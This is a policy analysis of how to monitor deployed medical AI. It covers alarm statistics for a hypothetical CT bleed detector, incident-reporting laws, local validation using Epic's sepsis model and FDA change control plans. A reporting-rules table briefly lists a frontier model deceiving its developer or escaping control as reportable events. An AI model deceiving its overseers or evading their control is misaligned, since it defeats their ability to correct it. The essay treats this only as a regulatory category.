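Software that drafts a reply to a patient or summarizes a medical record is harder to score, since two good summaries can differ in almost every sentence. Coleman and Pencina suggest counting four types of error: unintelligible text, plausible but false claims, accurate answers to questions the user didn't ask, and citations of sources that don't exist. Reviewers should also count important omissions, such as a drug allergy missing from an otherwise accurate summary.

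Hospitals can collect some evidence from how doctors use the drafts. Poursoltan and colleagues recommend recording how much doctors change, what they reject and how long they take. Frequent corrections to the same part of a draft indicate a fault. But a lack of corrections may only mean that doctors have stopped reading closely. A company therefore shouldn't be able to use the fact that few people edit its product's output as proof that the product is safe.

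Human reviewers make mistakes too. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study of AI models that extracted quality measures from hospital records. When the AI and the human reviewer disagreed, the AI was right nearly half the time.

A workable condition would require two clinicians to score a random sample of drafts each month against written criteria, with a third to settle disagreements. If the software talks to patients without a clinician present, the reviewers should also check whether it passed urgent cases to a person. Once they have sorted the sample into acceptable and unacceptable outputs, a company can set an alarm as it would for missed bleeds.

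### Setting an alarm

Dolin and colleagues propose treating each alarm as a statistical test with error rates fixed in advance. The alarm sounds when the results would be very unlikely if performance had fallen by no more than a tolerated amount. A regulator therefore has to decide how large a drop to tolerate, what rate of false alarms to accept and how quickly to catch a real decline.

Suppose auditors confirm 400 bleeds a month at the 20 hospitals that compare the CT tool's flags with final reports. At a detection rate of 92%, they would expect 32 misses. The standard deviation is √(400 × 0.92 × 0.08), or about 5.4, so an alarm that triggers at 49 misses has a threshold about three standard deviations above the expected number.

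| True detection rate | Expected misses in 400 bleeds | Chance of an alarm each month |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 32 | 0.2% |
| 90% | 40 | 8% |
| 88% | 48 | 46% |
| 85% | 60 | 95% |

If the tool stayed at 92%, a false alarm would occur about once in 40 years. The alarm would catch a fall to 85% quickly but would be much less useful for small declines. If the tool fell to 90%, it would miss 1,000 more bleeds a year across the 200 hospitals, but the alarm would take a year on average to sound.

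The company could add a second alarm, based on the total for the past 12 months, to catch slow drift, and keep the monthly alarm for sudden failures. Out of 4,800 bleeds, it would expect 384 misses, and the annual alarm would sound at 441, three standard deviations higher. If the system detected only 90% of bleeds for a full year, this alarm would sound about 97% of the time.

Tolerating a drop makes the alarm less sensitive. If the regulator considered 90% acceptable, the same standard of proof would require a monthly threshold of 58 misses. The alarm would then have only about a 64% chance of catching a fall to 85% in the first month.

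The starting figure of 92% is also uncertain, because it comes from a premarket test of 300 bleeds. If the true rate in the hospitals was 89% from the beginning, the alarm would sound about one month in four. The company might then ask to use 89% as its new baseline. That would stop the alarms, but hospitals bought a tool that the company said would detect 92% of bleeds. The rule should compare performance with the published figure as well as with recent months.

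An average can also hide a failure that affects only one group of patients or one make of scanner. Separate alarms for each group would help. Twenty alarms, each with the same 0.2% chance of sounding by mistake, would together produce a false alarm about every two years, which is still tolerable. With hundreds of groups, the company would need stricter thresholds or larger samples.

Companies already use simpler rules. *Using a large language model for postdeployment monitoring*, a summary on Aidoc's website, describes a study of 11,999 scans for blood clots in the lungs. The investigators defined drift as the tool disagreeing with radiologists' reports at a rate that stayed above a 95% confidence interval. Requiring a sustained rise reduces false alarms, but a safe harbor would have to specify how many weeks the rise must last.

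Waiting for complaints is a poor substitute for any of these rules. At the average hospital, a fall in sensitivity from 92% to 85% would raise the number of missed bleeds from 20 a year to about 38. If ten radiologists shared the work, each would find about four missed bleeds a year instead of two, and few would notice the change. Across all the hospitals, the tool would miss about 290 more bleeds every month.

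### How the existing channels perform

The FDA's MAUDE database depends on people noticing faults, but some faults don't show up in any single case. In an example from Babic and colleagues, an algorithm gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, but only 30 of them have it. The algorithm is clearly faulty, but no single prediction can be called wrong, because an 80% chance of disease leaves a 20% chance of being healthy. Doctors who find a tool useless may also ignore it instead of reporting the problem.

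When people do file a report, it can be hard to tell what went wrong. In 2019, a patient received a negative result from HeartFlow, a system that analyzes heart scans, and later had serious chest pain. A second scan showed that the first result was wrong, and the event went into MAUDE as an injury. After investigating, the company blamed an analyst rather than the software.

MAUDE seldom gives early warning either. Of the 903 AI devices that Ren and colleagues studied, only 52 had any report in the database by August 2024. Makers had recalled 43 of the devices, and 29 of those had no report. Makers may have found some of these faults through their own testing, which is what a regulator would want, but the evidence did not come from MAUDE. Lin and colleagues likewise found reports of harmful events for only 5.2% of AI devices.

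Makers had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with reported problems in how people used them, compared with 31 of the other 872. The link is uncertain after adjustment for other features, but it is another reason to log how staff use a tool.

Hospitals have a more private channel under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, which lets them send accounts of errors and near misses to Patient Safety Organizations. These organizations analyze the accounts and advise hospitals on prevention. The Act generally keeps this material out of lawsuits, but it doesn't protect the original medical record or excuse a hospital from reports that other laws require. In 2019, the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services reported that 59% of general acute-care hospitals worked with a Patient Safety Organization, and that nearly all of those found it valuable.

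Confidential reporting to patient safety organizations probably makes staff more candid, but it doesn't provide the total number of AI outputs, which is needed to calculate an error rate. The FDA and the public also see little of what is reported. In 2023, President Biden ordered the health department to work with these organizations on a common way to record clinical errors caused by AI, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A safe harbor could still use the organizations to investigate why staff acted on a wrong output, while the number of wrong outputs went to the regulator.

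Outside medicine, much of the evidence comes from public databases of news stories. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, examined 480 cases from one of these, the AI Incident Database. The organizations' own monitoring had detected only 24 (5%). Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits had revealed the rest. Among the cases serious enough for the EU's reporting rule, 83% showed no sign of a formal report.

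These figures exaggerate the failure of monitoring, since a company that finds and fixes a fault early may never appear in the news. A keyword search of news stories could also miss reports that companies filed privately. Mumtaz and colleagues found that 87.5% of the internally detected cases at least partly met the EU's monitoring standard, compared with 5.3% of the others. But they used how a case came to light as one of their signs of monitoring, so much of that difference follows from their method.

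Even with automatic monitoring, a safe harbor should require a simple way for doctors and patients to complain, in addition to the audits. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

### Whom to tell, and how soon

The new AI laws mostly require companies to report problems that have already caused serious harm. The European Union's AI Act covers a wide range of high-risk systems, while California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act cover only developers of the most advanced models.

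| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event to report | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model, or from loss of control over it; harm from a catastrophic risk; deception of the developer that materially raises such a risk | Same as California |
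| Usual deadline | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Shorter deadline | 10 days for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | |
| Includes events before any harm | No | Yes, for deception | Yes, for deception |

Sidhu and colleagues compare the definitions and give the European and Californian deadlines. New York's 72-hour deadline is from Governor Kathy Hochul's announcement when she signed the act in December 2025. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. An earlier version of the act would have tied reporting to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The final version, which applies from 2027, uses California's definition instead.

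The EU has also postponed its rules for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for systems in fields such as employment and education, and August 2, 2028, for AI built into products that have their own safety laws. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, confirms the 2027 date. Article 73 and the monitoring duty in Article 72 apply to high-risk systems, so they will probably have little effect before then.

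Even when these rules take effect, a slow decline in the CT tool wouldn't trigger them. In Europe, Article 73 wouldn't require a report until a missed bleed had seriously harmed someone. Even then, under the act's 2024 text, makers of medical devices report only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73, because separate device rules cover injuries. California and New York wouldn't require a report because the CT company doesn't develop frontier models. Article 72 does require providers to collect and analyze performance data throughout a system's life. But *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that it doesn't specify how to analyze the data, so a company could comply without anything like the alarm at 49 misses.

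Reporting deadlines under a monitoring safe harbor should therefore run from when the alarm sounds, whether or not anyone can identify an injured patient. The company might have one day to warn all 200 hospitals and two to tell the regulator. It won't know the cause by then, and the rule shouldn't require it to. The European Commission's draft form for incident reports initially requires only a description of what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves the definitive cause to a later report. The CT company could have 30 days to file that later report.

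The rule also has to say what counts as one incident. Sidhu and colleagues list as an unsolved problem whether repeated failures of the same kind are one event or many. If detection fell to 85% for a year, the company could call it one fault or 3,500 extra missed bleeds. It should have to file one report that gives the number of misses, since 3,500 separate reports would overwhelm the regulator and a single report without the number would hide the scale of the problem.

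Finally, the reports should all go to the same place. Mengesha and colleagues note that in the EU they will go to different authorities, with no duty to combine them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the EU's AI Office will receive incident reports for the systems it supervises, including systems built on a general-purpose model by that model's provider. This will bring some of the reports together, but not those for most hospital software.

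### What to publish

Mengesha and colleagues also point out that neither the European rules nor the two state laws require publication of these reports. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, describes the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy. If the reports stay private, only officials can use that evidence.

Publishing the number of incidents would not be enough. Mengesha and colleagues tried to count conversations in which US users sought support and chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but those 12 represented about 10,000 to 110,000 cases because a few summarized large numbers of conversations. Like the increase in reports about the CT tool, the increase in entries doesn't show whether the risk rose unless researchers also know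 how many conversations there were each year in which users sought support.

The CT company should publish the number of scans, confirmed bleeds and missed bleeds every three months, for each software version and make of scanner. Babic and colleagues suggest quarterly updates to the FDA on changes in training data and conditions of use, and the company could publish these with its counts. It should also state how many hospitals supplied data and how many dropped out, since the figures would improve if the worst-performing sites stopped taking part. Individual patients' cases and staff accounts can stay confidential.

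### Which products to watch

Surveillance costs money, and a hospital may use dozens of AI tools, so Coleman and Pencina would reserve extra surveillance for the riskier and less predictable ones. Their signs of unpredictability include learning during use, artificial training data, a poor match between the training data and the patients, and a design that can answer the same question in different ways. Predictable tools would stay under existing safety practices.

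Under their plan, tools that learn during use would be retested one, three, six and 12 months after deployment, and then once a year. A shared registry would collect totals from these tests and from live monitoring at all the hospitals using a product, so the hospitals could tell a general fault from a local one. Records software could gather much of the data automatically. Coleman and Pencina suggest that malpractice insurers might help pay, since they benefit when fewer patients are injured.

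The plan would help small hospitals, which can't afford a team of data scientists for every product. It would also keep a harmless scheduling tool from drawing attention away from one that recommends drug doses.

However, unpredictable output is a poor guide to which tools will fail. The CT tool always gives the same answer for the same scan and doesn't learn during use. If its training images resembled its patients' scans at first, Coleman and Pencina would probably leave it to existing practices, even though it could get worse when hospitals bought new scanners. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* notes that existing practices in radiology often amount to informal feedback from users, occasional audits and reports of harmful events. These methods are the least likely to reveal a gradual decline.

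A better way to choose products for audit is by how much harm an error could do and how likely the user is to notice it. By that test, the CT tool needs an audit because no single radiologist can see its detection rate fall. A program that drafts letters might need less monitoring despite its variable output, if someone reads each letter carefully. Every product with legal protection should keep a basic log, which costs little once the software is in place. The regulator can then order a full audit if the log shows a change in patients, equipment or use.

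Coleman and Pencina would also have makers and hospitals review bad trends before the FDA hears of them. They want to spare the agency alerts about problems caused by the local patient mix or poor installation rather than by the device. But a tool that fails with certain patients endangers similar patients elsewhere, and the maker has an interest in calling the problem local. The FDA should receive each alarm when the hospitals do, and the maker should send its explanation afterward.

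## Requiring each site to test the system on its own cases

An alarm that covers all 200 hospitals can fail to go off when the hypothetical CT tool performs badly at one of them. Suppose the tool flags 60% of bleeds at one average-sized hospital and 92% at all the others. That hospital misses 100 bleeds a year instead of 20, but the detection rate across the network falls only to 91.8%. A monitoring safe harbor can guard against this by requiring local validation, in which each site tests the system on its own cases before using it and at intervals afterwards.

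### Why one outside study is not enough

Researchers often test a medical model on patients from somewhere other than where it was developed, which is called external validation. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* that a good result in one such study proves little about how the model will perform at the next hospital. Researchers tend to choose outside datasets because they are available, and the result holds only for those patients at that time. Many models also use information about how a hospital delivers care, which differs from place to place. If a tool for predicting readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, Youssef and colleagues would want to know how that was possible. An outside dataset also can't show what staff will do with a model's output, which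 affects how useful the model is.

A longer version of the article, *All models are local* (2023), cites a study of 179 US healthcare facilities in which differences between the facilities' data significantly changed how well a model predicted deaths. Youssef and colleagues propose that every hospital test a model before using it and regularly after that, as software companies already do with their own models.

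Other researchers accept the same facts but still want external validation. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, expect performance to vary because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time. *From bedside to bench* calls external validation essential for any tool that will be used outside the setting where its developers built it, and recommends repeating it as populations and care change. The two camps are fairly close, since the first local test at a new hospital is an external validation, but they disagree about whether a developer should still have to pass an outside test first. Developers should have to, because one outside study can spare 200 hospitals from each discovering the same flaw, and a small hospital may never see enough cases to discover it.

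Youssef and colleagues would also let hospitals adjust a model to their own patients. This can improve its accuracy, but 200 hospitals might then run 200 versions, and results from one would be weaker evidence about the others. The adjustments would have to stay within the changes the FDA had authorized.

### Epic's sepsis model

In 2018 Epic Systems, a leading supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 from tests at three health systems. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

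*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 (7%) of these stays. The model's AUC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, it flagged 18% of all stays and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight to find one. The model added little to what doctors already did, since only 183 of the patients it flagged, or one in 38, had sepsis and hadn't received antibiotics in time.

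The move to a new hospital doesn't explain the whole gap. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, blamed Epic's definitions. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated onset to when a doctor intervened, so its model had partly learned to predict what doctors already suspected. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and left out alerts that came after a doctor had acted.

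In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) pooled three outside studies of Epic's sepsis model and got an AUC of 0.65. At nine hospitals in one network, the model's AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 and was lowest at the two where sepsis was most common. Epic's index for predicting which patients will deteriorate performed about as well in outside studies (pooled AUC of 0.79) as at Epic's own test sites (0.80).

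Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022 and let hospitals tune it to their past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had each tuned it. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it beat the old version at every site. But when each site set the threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 74% and 87% of the flagged patients didn't have sepsis. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 healthcare organizations still used the old one.

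The same model can also look good or bad depending on how a hospital scores it. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the second version at three hospitals in the Boston area without tuning it or showing staff its scores. The AUC was 0.86 when they judged the model once per hospital stay, but 0.62 when they judged each prediction separately, which is closer to what a nurse receiving alerts experiences. Judged by prediction, the model gave about 24 false alerts for every true one. Patients without sepsis typically stayed less than five hours, so judging by stay gave the model few chances to raise a false alarm about them. A safe harbor that required only a "local AUC" would let a hospital choose the higher figure, so the conditions have to specify how to calculate it.

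### Running the test

A hospital that wanted to use the CT tool would first test it on the most recent head scans in its archive. The scans would be consecutive, because hand-picking them can make the test easier. Six months of scans at the average hospital would include about 125 bleeds. *Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* (2025), a guide to introducing AI in radiology, also begins with offline tests on the institution's own data.

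The hospital would then run the tool silently on live scans. This can reveal problems that stored scans can't, such as a scanner whose images never reach the software. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* recommends running a tool silently after testing it on past records and before using it at the bedside.

Next, staff would compare the flags with the final radiology reports and later diagnoses. They would break the results down by scanner, patient age and time of day, and check whether the alert threshold suits the hospital. The threshold matters a great deal for tools that give a score. To catch 60% of sepsis cases with the second version of Epic's model, the University of Michigan needed a threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught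 far fewer cases.

The hospital should write down its pass mark before it sees the results. It could then accept the tool, reject it, or use it only on the scanners where it passed. In 2026 the American College of Radiology (ACR) approved guidance that imaging practices should run acceptance tests of this kind and set rules for when to stop using a tool.

The hospital would repeat the test once a year and after each software update or change of scanner. For an update, it could run the old and new versions on the same stored scans and have a radiologist review only the scans where they disagree. The new version could then run silently while the old one stays in service. Running the new version silently first isn't always possible. The four health systems that tested Epic's second version relied on its alerts for patient care, so Wong, Currey and colleagues couldn't run both versions silently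 side by side.

### How many bleeds a hospital needs

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether the CT tool detects 92% of its bleeds, as the company says, or only 85%. It accepts a 5% chance of failing a tool that really detects 92%, and it wants an 80% chance of catching one that detects 85%. On the normal curve, these choices correspond to 1.645 and 0.84 standard deviations. The number of bleeds it needs is

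n = (1.645 × √(0.92 × 0.08) + 0.84 × √(0.85 × 0.15))² / (0.92 − 0.85)² ≈ 114.

An exact calculation gives a slightly higher number, 114 bleeds, of which the hospital would expect the tool to miss about nine at 92% sensitivity and 17 at 85%. The average hospital, with 250 bleeds a year, sees 114 in less than six months. A hospital with 25 a year needs more than four and a half years, by which time it may have replaced its scanner and installed several new versions of the software. Searching the archive doesn't solve this, because scans from four years ago may be poor evidence of how the tool performs today.

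A site can answer other questions with fewer cases. The next table assumes that the small hospital runs 500 scans a year and the tool's published false alarm rate is 5%.

| What the hospital wants to detect | Cases needed | Hospital with 250 bleeds a year | Hospital with 25 bleeds a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection of 60% instead of 92% | 10 bleeds | 2 weeks | 5 months |
| Detection of 85% instead of 92% | 114 bleeds | 5.5 months | 4.6 years |
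| The same, for each of two equally busy scanners | 228 bleeds | 11 months | 9 years |
| False alarms on 10% of clear scans instead of 5% | 150 clear scans | 2 weeks | 4 months |

A small hospital can find out within months whether the tool has failed badly or is giving its radiologists far too many false alarms. It can't by itself detect a moderate loss of accuracy, so if a statute required it to, the resulting certificate would be worthless.

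The number of cases a hospital needs also depends on the burden of proof. Under the calculation, the tool counts as good until enough misses show otherwise, so a hospital with very few cases would nearly always pass it. If the hospital instead had to show that the tool detects more than 85% of bleeds, it would need about 136 bleeds, and the tool would not pass until there was enough data. This rule is safer before first use, provided that small hospitals can count evidence from elsewhere.

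Some test results will be wrong. If a tool detected 92% of bleeds everywhere and all 200 hospitals tested it, it would fail at about ten of them by chance. A failed test should therefore lead to a larger sample and a warning to staff, and the developer should lose its protection only if the larger sample confirms the problem.

### Pooling cases

Ten hospitals that each see 25 bleeds a year could together collect 114 in under six months. Pooling on a much larger scale is already practical. *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT* used 332,809 head scans that 37 radiology practices performed in about six months.

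A pooled result is an average, so it can hide poor performance at one hospital. If nine of the ten hospitals had a detection rate of 92% and the tenth had 60%, the group's rate would be about 89%, and the tenth might wrongly assume that its own system was working well. Pooling works best among hospitals with similar scanners and patients, and each should still run the ten-bleed check on its own.

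The ACR's registry, Assess-AI, is set up for this kind of comparison. Hospitals send it the AI's results, details of the scan and the patient, and the radiologist's report with identifying details removed. A language model extracts the findings from the report, and the registry calculates how often the AI's results matched them. Each hospital can compare its rate with a national benchmark and with the rates at similar facilities. The registry covers 12 uses of AI, including detecting brain bleeds. Health Imaging's *Concerns raised over how hospitals can validate radiology AI algorithms* describes how such data could be used to trace a decline to one portable X-ray unit after a software upgrade.

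ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs* lists fees from $1,500 to $12,500, depending on the number of radiologists and imaging locations, plus $500 for organizations new to the ACR's registries. Even a small hospital could probably afford that, but it would also need staff to connect its systems and investigate disagreements. The ACR calls the extracted findings "surrogate ground truth" because no radiologist checks them. A safe harbor that relied on the registry would also need the searches for later diagnoses, because radiologists miss some bleeds too.

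An outside laboratory could instead test the tool for a hospital that has no data scientists. The laboratory would bring expertise and independence from the developer, but it would have no more local scans showing bleeds than the hospital does. It would have to pool them with scans from similar machines elsewhere.

### How many hospitals test now

A study by Nong and colleagues in *Health Affairs* found that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias, Healthcare Dive reported. The figures were higher in a later federal survey, reported in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025). It found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of those, 82% had evaluated at least a few of their models for accuracy,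 74% had done so for bias, and 79% had done some evaluation or monitoring after installation.

Most of the difference probably comes from the surveys' counting methods. In the federal data, 63% of hospitals had evaluated most or all of their models for accuracy in 2023, close to Nong's 61%, and the figure rose to 71% in 2024. But on what appears to be the same measure, the 2024 figure was 76% for hospitals in multihospital systems and 41% for independent hospitals.

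Even these figures probably overstate how much local validation takes place. Hospitals reported on themselves, and about half of those invited responded. The survey asked about tests on data from "your hospital or health system," so a small hospital could answer yes because its parent had run a test in another city. It didn't ask how many cases the hospital used, so a check of 20 patients counted the same as one of 2,000. The survey covered models that work through the electronic health record, so the rate for imaging software may differ.

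The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists Nong and colleagues' possible reasons why hospitals skip tests, including cost, a lack of technical skill, no financial incentive and a belief that testing isn't required. A safe harbor that protected only developers would remove none of these obstacles.

### Who should pay

Suppose a proper local test costs $20,000 a year per hospital, an invented figure. Testing at all 200 hospitals then costs $4 million a year, or an average of $4 a scan. If each hospital pays for its own test, a small one with 500 scans a year pays $40 a scan and will be tempted to skip the test or give up the tool.

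The developer is the better party to charge, because it receives the legal protection and can spread the cost over all its customers. But if it paid for each test separately, it would have a reason to stop selling to small hospitals, and if it ran the tests itself, it could choose convenient cases. Having the developer pay $4 a scan into a registry it doesn't control would avoid both problems. Hospitals would probably bear much of the charge through higher prices, but a small hospital would pay no more per scan than a large one.

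### Who would face the lawsuits

Developers of medical software are already hard to sue. Stanford HAI's *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (2024), by Neel Guha and Michelle Mello, draws on 51 court decisions about physical injuries involving software, some from outside healthcare. Courts have hesitated to apply product liability law to something intangible, and most states require the patient to show that a safer design was possible, which is difficult when nobody outside the company can inspect the model. A manufacturer can also often meet its duty to warn by informing the doctor instead of the patient.

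Local validation could shift more of the legal risk to hospitals. If a hospital tests the CT tool, finds an 85% detection rate and keeps using it unchanged, a patient has strong evidence of negligence. If the hospital skips a test that the safe harbor calls for, the patient can cite that too. If a liability shield protects the developer, the patient could sue only the hospital and its radiologists.

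Only the hospital can decide to switch off a tool that fails on its own scanners, and it should be liable for ignoring a bad result. But it shouldn't be liable for a flaw in the software that its test was too small to detect. The statute could presume that a hospital took due care in adopting the tool if it ran the required checks, sent its data to the registry and acted on the results. If the developer were shielded too, patients injured by a flaw the test missed would need a compensation fund.

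Contracts could undo this division. Guha and Mello advise hospitals to negotiate licenses that limit their liability, but a small hospital has little power to change a large vendor's terms. A developer could offer the tool only to hospitals that agreed to cover its legal costs. The safe harbor should deny protection to developers that pass their liability to hospitals by contract.

### Would the condition favor large vendors?

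CPI's *Beyond the Algorithm*, by the healthcare lawyer Douglas Grimm and the investment adviser Douglas McCormack, argues that continuing oversight of AI favors large companies, which can spread the cost of monitoring over many products. It cites industry estimates that a digital health start-up should budget $75,000 to $250,000 for basic regulatory and security costs, and more than $500,000 if it needs FDA clearance. In PYMNTS's *Healthcare AI Rules Shift Risk From Regulators to Hospitals*, Grimm and McCormack say that lighter review before sale doesn't remove this advantage, because the costs move to monitoring and lawsuits.

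Their argument is plausible, but their evidence is mostly about how concentrated the market already is, and that concentration has other causes. They also advise healthcare businesses on the kind of rules they describe. Local validation could even help a start-up. A hospital that ran two tools silently on the same scans could see that the unknown company's product was better, instead of relying on the bigger company's reputation. Epic's first sepsis model performed poorly despite the company's size.

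Records vendors have a more serious advantage in their access to data. About 80% of hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024 got at least some of it from their records vendor, according to Chang and colleagues. That vendor's software already holds the patient histories needed for a local test, while an outside company has to negotiate for access and build a connection. A safe harbor could protect records vendors only if they let hospitals export the same data, in the same format, to test a competitor's product.

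## Approving future changes in advance

A hospital can learn from a local test that the CT tool has become less accurate, but only the company can retrain it. The company may then need a new FDA review before it releases the retrained version. It can avoid that review if it submits a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) when it applies to sell the device. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again, as long as it follows the plan. A PCCP is one of the closest things in US device law to a monitoring safe harbor.

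### What the law allows

The FDA proposed predetermined change control plans in 2019 because significant changes to a device generally require a new submission, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. In December 2022 Congress amended the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act by adding section 515C, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Predetermined change control plans for devices*. Under this section, a company with premarket approval (PMA) needs no supplemental application for a change that is consistent with its approved plan. A parallel provision covers 510(k) devices, and the FDA also authorizes plans through De Novo classification. The law applies to all devices, with or without AI.

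A device with a plan must still go through its first review. The U.S. Code lets the FDA approve a plan only if the device "remains safe and effective without any change." A company therefore can't put a weak product on sale by promising to improve it later. The statutory section also doesn't protect anyone from damages claims, so an injured patient's right to sue still depends on the ordinary rules of preemption.

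Congress also limited how far unreviewed changes can spread. Under the U.S. Code, a company seeking 510(k) clearance must compare its device with the FDA-reviewed version of an existing device (its own or another company's), not a version later changed under a plan. Otherwise, small changes could build up from product to product without the FDA reviewing the results.

The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for changes that a provider defines at the first assessment. However, *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the act doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be.

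### What goes into a plan

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan for an AI device into three parts. The agency issued a new edition in August 2025, which Brown and Szewczyk (2025) summarize in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. The guidance isn't binding, and plans are optional.

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change. The FDA wants a small number of specific changes that the company can test. Suitable changes include retraining to improve accuracy and adding support for more makes of scanner. The device must keep the same intended use. The company should also state how often it expects to update the software, whether updates install automatically and whether every hospital will get the same version.

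The second part, the modification protocol, explains how the company will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release it, and sets the pass marks for each change. The company should keep test cases separate from training cases and compare each new version with both the previous version and the original. If the protocol let the CT tool's detection rate for bleeds fall by three percentage points with each version, four updates could take it from 92% to 80%. A three-point limit measured from the original would stop the decline at 89%.

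The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

The FDA reviews the plan along with the device and authorizes the plan only if it accepts every change in it. If the company can't resolve the reviewers' objections, it can withdraw the plan and still get the device authorized. Altering a plan later generally requires a new submission.

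A company needs a new submission if it makes a significant change that isn't in its plan, or if it tests a planned change differently from how the plan describes. In one of the FDA's examples, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings. The plan covers the retraining, but the company has to use a different reference standard (its source of correct answers) from the one in the plan, so it needs a new submission. A company that departs from its plan generally breaks the law, and the FDA can have the product seized or seek a court order against the company.

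### Retraining the CT tool

Suppose new scanners now image half of the bleeds at the 200 hospitals. The tool detects 84% of these bleeds, compared with 92% on the older scanners. Overall, it detects 88% and misses 6,000 bleeds a year.

The company's plan allows it to retrain the tool on images from new scanners up to twice a year and release one version to every hospital. Before release, it must test the new version on 500 bleeds from each group of scanners and on a set of clear scans. To pass, the new version must be clearly better on the new scanners and raise false alarms on no more than 6% of clear scans. On the older scanners, the test must also rule out a loss of three percentage points or more, with 95% confidence.

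| | Current version | First retraining | Second retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeds flagged, new scanners | 420 of 500 (84%) | 465 of 500 (93%) | 460 of 500 (92%) |
| Bleeds flagged, older scanners | 460 of 500 (92%) | 445 of 500 (89%) | 458 of 500 (91.6%) |
| Largest plausible loss, older scanners | | 4.9 points | 2.1 points |
| False alarms on clear scans | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Result | | Fail | Pass |

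On the older scanners, the first retrained version flags 10 bleeds that the current version misses, but it misses 25 that the current version flags. The net loss is 15 bleeds, or 3 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is √(10 + 25 − 15²/500) / 500, or about 1.18 points. Adding 1.645 standard errors to the observed loss gives 4.9 points, so the version fails.

The FDA expects the plan to state that the company will record such a failure and not release the change. The company may repeat the test if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan, such as corrupted image files, but that isn't the case here.

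The pass mark blocked a version that would have reduced missed bleeds across all the hospitals from 6,000 a year to 4,500. However, that version would have increased missed bleeds among patients scanned on the older machines from 2,000 to 2,750. The company could have avoided this increase by giving the new version only to hospitals with new scanners, but that would require a new submission because its plan promised one version for everyone.

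A few months later, the company retrains the tool again with more images from older scanners and tests it on fresh scans. (For simplicity, the current version scores the same as before.) The new version flags 12 bleeds that the current version misses, but misses 14 that the current version flags. It passes the test, and the tool will now miss about 4,100 bleeds a year.

The company then sends every hospital a notice with the new version number, the reason for the change and the test results for each group of scanners. It updates the tool's labeling with the same information. The hospitals can run their own checks before switching.

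The plan wouldn't let the company use the same images to add a detector for skull fractures. The FDA gives a similar example of software that moves X-rays showing misplaced feeding tubes up a radiologist's reading list. The maker can retrain the software and extend it to more X-ray machines under its plan, but needs a new submission to make it detect collapsed lungs.

Repeated attempts make it more likely that a worse version will pass the test. A version that is three points worse has a 5% chance of passing. If the company tests ten such versions on fresh scans, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The FDA asks companies how they will prevent bias when they reuse test cases, but its guidance doesn't limit the number of attempts, so a plan should set a limit.

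### A real update

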